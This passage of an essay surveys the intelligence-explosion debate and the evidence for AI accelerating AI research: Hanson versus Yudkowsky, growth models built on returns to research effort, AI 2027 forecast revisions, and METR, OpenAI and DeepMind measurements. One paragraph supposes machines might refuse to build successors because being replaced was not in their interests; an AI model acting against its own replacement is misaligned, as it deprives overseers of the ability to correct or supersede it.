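Hanson found one real attempt. Douglas Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a team that used its own inventions. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. It had never become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that a good tool requires thousands of small insights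 as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a team makes a tool 50 percent better, but the tool accounts for only 5 percent of the team's performance, the team gets 2.5 percent better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25 percent. Engelbart's software made it easier to copy and paste text, but his team members did most of their work with their brains, which he couldn't redesign. In Yudkowsky's view, people have improved their tools and methods enormously over nearly all of human history while using the same brains, so an AI that could rewrite its own workings would be unprecedented.

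Hanson was not persuaded, arguing that a machine that can change its own design may not know which changes would help. He said that economies already contain many feedback loops, such as the one between population and invention, and that none has let one group take over the world. In his history of the world economy, each of the three growth modes spread its gains more equally than the one before. He preferred to rely on concepts that economists had tested in many settings. Yudkowsky answered that those concepts all assume unmodified human minds, and that this assumption would fail. When the two debated before a live audience in 2011, 85 people voted for one side or the other beforehand and 65 did so afterwards.

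Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's predictions have held up well. Hanson expected emulated human brains to come first, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his position as less relevant now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano took over the case for gradual change in 2018. Yudkowsky thought a small project with the right insight might quickly overtake the others, but the leading systems have come from several large companies spending heavily on computation. This fits Hanson's 2011 claims that AI mostly advances when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more intensively, and that large amounts of data work better than elegant theories. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that most innovation consists of many small advances and that, judged by citations, no academic field progresses mainly through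 a few large leaps. He also says human-level AI is probably at least a century away, far later than most forecasters now expect.

Hanson objects to the idea that one machine would leave the rest behind. He predicted very fast growth himself, writing of a world economy that doubles in weeks. Good never said that the design of each new machine must stay secret. If dozens of companies copy one another's improvements, the explosion happens across the industry, and how power is divided is a separate question.

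### What the argument cannot do without

Good assumed a machine better than people at every intellectual activity, but his argument doesn't require one. A system that surpassed people only at AI research could start the process, and Chalmers thinks that in principle a system well below human level overall could too, if it could improve itself. The argument also doesn't depend on infinite growth, a single measure of intelligence or a single winner.

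The argument assumes that someone will keep building smarter machines. Chalmers thought that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation. People might decide against building the machines, or the machines might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they concluded that being replaced was not in their interests. A single machine that badly wanted a smarter successor could be enough to continue the process if it came first, but if others already existed, they might stop it. When Chalmers discussed this at the West Point military academy, most of the cadets and staff thought the American government would not try to prevent such machines from being built, since a foreign power might then build them first.

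The argument's other essential premise is that each improvement helps enough with the next one, for enough generations. How strong this premise must be depends on the timetable. Thorstad treats it as an extraordinary claim, and for some versions of the argument it is. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in under eighteen months. Chalmers's version is much less demanding. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, as he supposes at one point, reaching it in thirty years requires growth of about 17 percent a year, less than half the rate of Moore's law.

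Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his paper doesn't establish that. It does show that Good and Chalmers gave little reason to believe the feedback would stay strong, which is a fair criticism. Neither of them measured how much harder AI research gets as it advances, or how much more of that research a better AI system can do.

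## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Since the 1980s, computer scientists and economists have tried to express the feedback argument as equations in which AI does research and the research improves AI. Whether progress accelerates or fades in these models depends mostly on one number, which researchers have so far estimated only roughly.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

One of the earliest such models, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), starts with a machine about as good at solving problems as a human scientist. Solomonoff asked what would happen if somebody kept buying copies and put them to work on computer science. At the time, computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years. He assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, so twice as many would cut the doubling time to two years.

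Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on machines, scaled so that R = 1 would buy a second community in one year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = R × x
d(ln x)/dt = A × c

where A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, which makes x double every four years as long as c stays at 1. Together the equations give

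dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. This takes less than five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and about 21 years if R is 0.01.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so the hardware for 10,000 brains, enough to match the whole field, would cost $100 billion. Falling prices would reduce that to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on (R = 0.1) puts the infinity point around 2036, if someone has already worked out how to build the first machine. He thought that step might take one to fifty years.

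Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity and took it as a sign that the equations break down near that point. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. With R at 0.1, the equations give a community 1.6 times its starting size after four years, about 4 times after eight and 12 times after ten. Growth passes a hundredfold only in the last couple of months, in the part of the curve he distrusted.

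In his second equation, he also makes the optimistic assumption that a community of fixed size keeps doubling computing power every four years forever, which means that ideas never get harder to find. Thorstad's figures for semiconductors contradict this.

### The returns to research effort

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to mean how much better a mind gets when it spends its thinking on improving minds. He proposed that each side in the debate write down the curve it believed these returns follow, so that people could check which curves were inconsistent with the history of evolution, computer chips or chess programs. He left the shape of the curve as an open question.

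Most recent models borrow one from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described how a growing number of researchers produces new technology. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the version for AI:

dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, or how much work an AI system gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at one time usually discover less than twice as much. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

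With a fixed number of human researchers, S grows more slowly than an exponential. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as a threshold of r = 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, or the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

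The effect on timing is easiest to see when λ is 1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months |
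| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 174 months |

At r = 1.2, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in a little over six years, and the formula reaches infinity after about nine years. At r = 0.7, the tenth doubling alone takes more than 14 years. Duplicated work makes both the acceleration and the slowdown gentler but doesn't move the threshold. If the first doubling took one month instead of twelve, everything in the table would happen in a twelfth of the time.

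In *Dynamics*, Toby Ord raises two reservations about such models. First, S measures efficiency, so the models describe a growing number of equally able researchers, not smarter ones. He regards this as a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence. Second, S becomes infinite partly because of the choice of formula. If dS/dt is proportional to S × log S, for example, S follows a double exponential, which stays finite.

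### Limits on computing power and parallel work

AI researchers need computing power to run and to do experiments, and better software does not create more chips. If research output is the square root of labour times computing power, and computing power is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises output by only 41 percent. This halves λ, so an r of 1.2 falls to 0.6, and successive doublings take 12, 15 and 19 months instead of 12, 10.7 and 9.5.

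The limit can be tighter than that. If output is the harmonic mean of labour and computing power, and both start at 1, then an unlimited number of researchers can at most double output. Economists call such inputs complements. If the two are substitutes, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing smaller and cleverer experiments, and the limit matters less as more researchers are added.

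*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research. They were substitutes in the paper's basic model, but complements in a second model that allowed for the growing size of the most advanced systems. The data do not show which model is right, which is unsurprising given that two of the four companies did not exist before 2021.

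The disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. But in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss inventions that help only at large scale. Their examples include the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. AI researchers with small experimental budgets might test the next such invention, see no benefit and abandon it.

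Companies also have to divide their chips between experiments, training and running the AIs that do research. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a shortage of chips for any of these uses can weaken the feedback loop, and so can a shortage of people if AI can do only part of the work.

Training data could also run short. Developers can make their own for programming and mathematics, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how they keep the solutions that pass and train the next system on them. Answers are also easier to check than to find in much of AI research, but mostly not in biology. A data shortage is therefore more likely to make progress uneven across fields than to stall the loop at the start.

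The benefit of adding researchers who work in parallel is also uncertain. Solomonoff thought progress would speed up more than proportionally to their number, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, whereas scientists have to talk to each other. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam looked at experiments with teams of AI agents and found nearly the opposite. Larger teams solved many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrank very quickly and sometimes stopped. If that holds for AI research, λ is far below 1 and r falls with it. Naam acknowledges that there are few such experiments, and today's agents may simply be bad at working together.

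### Estimates of r

In Davidson's 2023 revision of Cotra's model, AI speeds up research on both software and hardware as it automates more of the work. He measured the speed of the transition by the time between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

Davidson's later work at Forethought considered software alone. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth argued that fully automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion without any new chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden 2025) estimated the explosion's size from three inputs: how much automation initially speeds up research, the value of r (which ranged from 0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The paper concluded that the explosion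 had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period.

The third input is close to guesswork. One estimate of the limit extrapolates from how current language models improve with size and data. It involves an ideal brain as small as a honeybee's that learns for a million years, and Tillman doubts the estimate.

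Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have since used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. That result assumes a fast start. If the first doubling takes 12 months, as in the table above, the same speed-up takes about eight years at r = 1.2 and three at r = 1.9.

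The estimates also describe a period when companies were adding chips as well as researchers. If some of the gains really came from larger experiments, r would be lower once the number of chips stopped growing, perhaps low enough to fall below 1. Chan and colleagues accept that the evidence on computing power is mixed and ask for governments to require better data from the companies. (Davidson is one of the paper's authors, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.)

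Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research that is only partly automated at the start. In his model, AI improves by learning to do more research tasks and by doing the tasks it already knows more efficiently. An explosion requires each kind of improvement to be fast enough, no matter how fast the other is. He estimates that AI is learning new tasks quickly enough but that its efficiency gains are right at the threshold. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether one would occur.

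Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* is more sceptical, estimating that the feedback loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, even with AI doing all the research. That is far below an r of 1.9, and nobody outside the companies has the data to resolve the difference. The estimates rule out Good's certainty that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but they don't support Thorstad's confidence that it won't, since several put r at or above the threshold.

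### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research during 2027, and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, supported it with quantitative models.

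When *AI 2027* came out, the group's median forecasts were later than 2027, though many readers took that year as their central prediction. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Its timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's median at publication for an AI that could do all of a company's programming was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, but he had added time for mistakes in the model that he couldn't identify.

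The group has changed its dates several times since. It now uses three milestones. An "automated coder" is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that the company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually every task.

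| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (the story) | Superintelligence | End of 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |
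| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |

The December 2025 revision prompted headlines about doomsday being delayed, including The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April the forecasts were getting earlier again.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the story with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. Later data raised this to about 75 percent. Such checks are rare in this field, and the writers could do this one only because they had made so many numerical predictions.

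### How the AI Futures models work

The December 2025 model relied on time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes half the time. The model assumed that an automated coder would arrive once the time horizon reached a very high value. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects mainly that this makes the date depend on a quantity nobody can estimate well. The December 2025 model has 33 parameters, while METR's alternative has eight. Changing just one of the 33, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

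By August the AI Futures Project agreed that the method had "huge weaknesses", including doubt about whether any time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's programmers work with AI. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

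Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. He also mentioned 1.04 as a rough lower bound for present uplift, based on a METR study. Starting from 1.04 takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to spring 2030. This calculation is much easier to check than a model with 33 parameters, but the date still depends on how far one trusts programmers' reports of their own speed.

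All the methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

Three months later, a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was higher than the model had predicted. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent. When the group kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, the median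 date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match an estimate for May.

The group could not confidently explain why the model had been wrong, so the filtered result deserves little weight. Several simpler extrapolations of recent trends, which don't need the full model, put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These support the November forecast better, but METR's estimate was still the largest single reason for the change. METR thought the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

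### Hours, months or years

Vinge expected the runaway to take from hours to months once the first superhuman machine existed. He also thought software would be the hard part, so hardware would be well ahead of the human brain by the time the software worked. Current estimates support this prediction. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI can do expert-level research at about the running cost of today's systems, a single leading company's chips could do the work of millions of top human researchers.

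Most of the models still give a slower transition than Vinge did. Davidson's 2023 median was three years, though from a much earlier starting point than Vinge's. *AI 2027* goes from automated programming to superintelligence in less than a year, and a more recent, simple model by Davidson takes about a year if a software explosion happens at all. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added training time to its model, which made very fast transitions less likely.

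Large training runs can take three months or more. If every generation of AI needs one, a company can produce at most four generations a year. If each generation were four times as efficient as the last, software would still improve 256-fold in that year, but slowly enough for people to follow. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing system without retraining it from the beginning, though nobody knows how much time this can save. On these models, a runaway lasting months is therefore possible if r is well above 1 and chips are not the limit. A runaway lasting hours would require machines that improve themselves with almost no training or experiments, which none of the models includes.

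## What measurements of AI systems show

Vinge, Good and Moravec had no direct measure of general machine ability. Moravec could look up the price of a chip or a chess program's results, but a chess program could do nothing else, so its results were little evidence of how close machines were to doing a person's job. Since March 2025, METR has measured AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, and in 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing data on how much of their own research AI does. The AI Futures Project and other forecasters now use these measurements in their models.

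### How METR computes a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same ones. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each system's successes and failures. In simplified form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is four hours and k is 1, the system succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. The hours describe how difficult a task is for people, and the AI may finish it in minutes.

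In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continues, horizons will reach a working month (170 hours) in autumn 2027 and a working year in autumn 2028.

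Measurements of the longest horizons are the least certain, because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers more than a year of progress at the current pace.

Equal multiples of task length also do not always mean equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that, for AI, thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons could rise quickly through the lower range without any change in the underlying rate of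 progress. This affects how to read the earlier part of METR's chart more than the latest trend, because the best models passed that range some time ago.

A more basic complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. Witkin's main objections in *Against the METR graph* are that computers score every task automatically, that mistakes rarely have consequences, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were unusually slow, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time might not change. Automatic scoring matters more because AI companies train their models on problems with checkable answers, so a test made of such problems favours the skills they were trained on.

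METR has started to test judgement as well. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR does find that models are improving on work that is hard to score, but a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can do every 27-hour job.

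### Agents at work inside OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks from OpenAI's staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models.

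METR's formula allows a rough comparison between OpenAI's results and METR's. A curve through OpenAI's March success rates gives a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and one through its two October rates gives about 2.2 hours. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but the October horizon is only a twelfth of METR's 27 hours.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such gaps that the benchmarks badly mislead people about both the ability of AI and its rate of growth. He estimates that the tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. The curves fitted to OpenAI's data also give 16 minutes for October, and about 13 for March, so there was hardly any growth on this measure. Both readings can be right, because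 agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. The fit is crude, though, because it uses only two success rates for each month.

One explanation for part of the gap is that METR times people who have the right skills but don't know the particular project. Someone who knows the project might work up to ten times faster. That would account for most of the twelvefold difference at 50 percent success, but Naam's figures would still differ by a factor of three to four. As the agents improve, researchers may also give them harder jobs, which would hide some of the progress.

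OpenAI's specialists mostly credited humans with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited humans with all the key ideas. Some who worked on pretraining, the first stage, had developed solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

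### Whether AI can choose the experiments

Good's argument requires machines that are skilled at design, which includes deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated this skill by splitting the work between two AI agents. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, which was the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The test had eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

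The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95 percent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two results are compatible because later hours of computing tend to add less than earlier ones. If scores rise with the fifth root of computing time, for example, a model that scores 15 percent higher at every point needs only half the time to reach a given score. Forecasters should use the efficiency figure to estimate how much more AI can do with a fixed supply of chips, but it overstates how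 fast the models' results are improving relative to people's.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so this doesn't show that the models are less inventive than people. The problems may not have required invention. The models were worse at telling a real improvement from chance, and one of the strongest, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half or more, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

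An earlier test gave a weaker result. METR used a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time, which volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models each got up to $10,000 to improve on the state of the contest in March 2026. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the changes measured for two others were only noise. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain costs people about $2,500, so AI was cheaper only on budgets of up to $3,300. Neither test refutes the other, because both of the better models are older than Opus 5.5 and the contest was already highly optimised.

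### From more code to faster progress

AI companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Suppose programmers write 100 lines a day. If AI adds 900 more, its share is 90 percent and output has grown tenfold. If the programmers just hand over 90 of their 100 lines, the share is again 90 percent, but output hasn't changed at all. Measures of activity, of what staff think, and of actual progress give very different answers:

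| Measure | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working time of agents per researcher | OpenAI | 11 times as much |
| Code merged per day | Anthropic | 8 times as much as in 2021–2024 |
| Productivity with the best internal model, as staff report it | Anthropic | About 12 times |
| Growth of a capability index | Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Growth of a capability index | OpenAI | 16.4 points a year, against 14 in an outside estimate for the whole field |
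| Growth of a capability index | Google DeepMind | No significant change |

A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number. The three companies' indices differ, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from the eightfold increase in code that researchers at Anthropic must be getting more than twice as much done, provided that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling what researchers get done doesn't double a laboratory's progress, because their experiments have to share the same chips. If output rises only with the square root of labour, doubling their work could mean just 1.4 times the progress, despite eight times the code.

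Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. METR, which measured how long programmers took with and without AI in a trial reported in February 2026, warned that people's reports of their own speed can be quite unreliable. Among newly recruited programmers, it found a difference of about 4 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. But it thought the true benefit could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that AI helps most tended to drop out of the study.

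METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that a whole company has sped up. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined internal scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on staff and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR's researchers tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up, but that their estimate of the speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when they include other companies' models.

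Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publishing that evidence would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their explanation conflicts with METR's view less than it seems to, since a company that pays for more AI agents is also spending more.

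Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

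However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google released newer models between the October data and the interview, so something may have changed. If nothing did, the October data deserve more weight, because a measured trend is better evidence than an executive's account of its causes.

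### The fall in pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models on the company's own code, going back several years. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

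Standard scaling laws predict that a company increasing its computation at a steady pace will see progress slow down rather than speed up. If each tenfold increase in computation removes a tenth of the avoidable loss, the avoidable part goes from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each step gains less than the last. For its progress to speed up, OpenAI must have either put much more computation into pretraining or found much better methods. An AI that helps with research would be expected to produce better methods.

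But the comparison starts from a period when loss improved very slowly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's gains in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training, so part of the sevenfold figure may only reflect renewed attention to pretraining. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it used only a small amount of text for the test.

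### What would distinguish a runaway

AI can improve very fast, at a steady exponential rate, just because companies buy more computing power each year. In a runaway, each doubling would take less time than the last, and this would continue even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Doubling times on measures of AI progress have shortened. METR's time horizons took more than seven months to double before 2024, and TasteVal's measure of efficiency also changed pace. But each record contains only one clear change, which human inventions can cause as well as research done by AI. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The gains were largest in programming and mathematics, where that training works best. People developed reasoning models before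 AI agents were doing much research.

Nobody has observed continued acceleration with a fixed number of chips, which would be the clearest evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August, but also had much more computing power than before. A company could get closer to an answer by giving some teams AI agents and others only more chips, for long enough to see whether the advantage of the teams with agents grew.

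Whether one speed-up leads to another depends on whether the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. METR's range for Anthropic's pace, 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, is far too wide to settle this. METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress within a year and found no significant ones, but it was not confident in that assessment. There is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up research in at least one company, but still poor evidence on whether the process can sustain itself.

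### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge's 1993 paper listed signs to expect as the singularity approached. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, leaving the truly productive work to a steadily smaller elite, until lasting technological unemployment arrived. He also expected ideas to spread faster, with even radical ones soon becoming commonplace.

Automation has clearly moved to higher-level work since 1993, when the tools Vinge had in mind did algebra and technical drawing. In 2026, agents monitor training runs and, on problems with clear scores, choose experiments more efficiently than the best of the recruited experts. There are also hints of the smaller elite that Vinge expected to do the productive work. At OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile used about seven times as much AI as the median researcher in September and almost ten times as much in October, measured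 at list prices. These figures measure how much AI researchers use, which is not the same as how productive they are.

Unemployment from AI has not reached AI researchers themselves. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Yet the company was hiring more people for safety research at the time. The spread of ideas is harder to judge. Self-improving AI took sixty years to go from speculation in Good's paper to something OpenAI wants the law to require companies to report on.

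Vinge also thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved. People who measure AI have already had a milder surprise. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the usual pace this year. Mowshowitz was more surprised by their reaction than by the finding, since the companies had been saying much the same thing for months.

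## How past predictions fared and what experts forecast now

METR's measurements cover only a few years, but people have been predicting human-level AI for more than sixty years, and some of the dates they gave have passed. The accuracy of those predictions affects how much to trust new ones, including forecasts by expert panels.

### The headline dates

Good was wrong, because by 2000 nobody had built a machine better than every person at every intellectual activity. His prediction would have failed even under a far weaker definition, since no machine could hold an ordinary conversation.

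Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, which leaves four years. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which no person had done. But Vinge meant an intelligence that surpasses people in general, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

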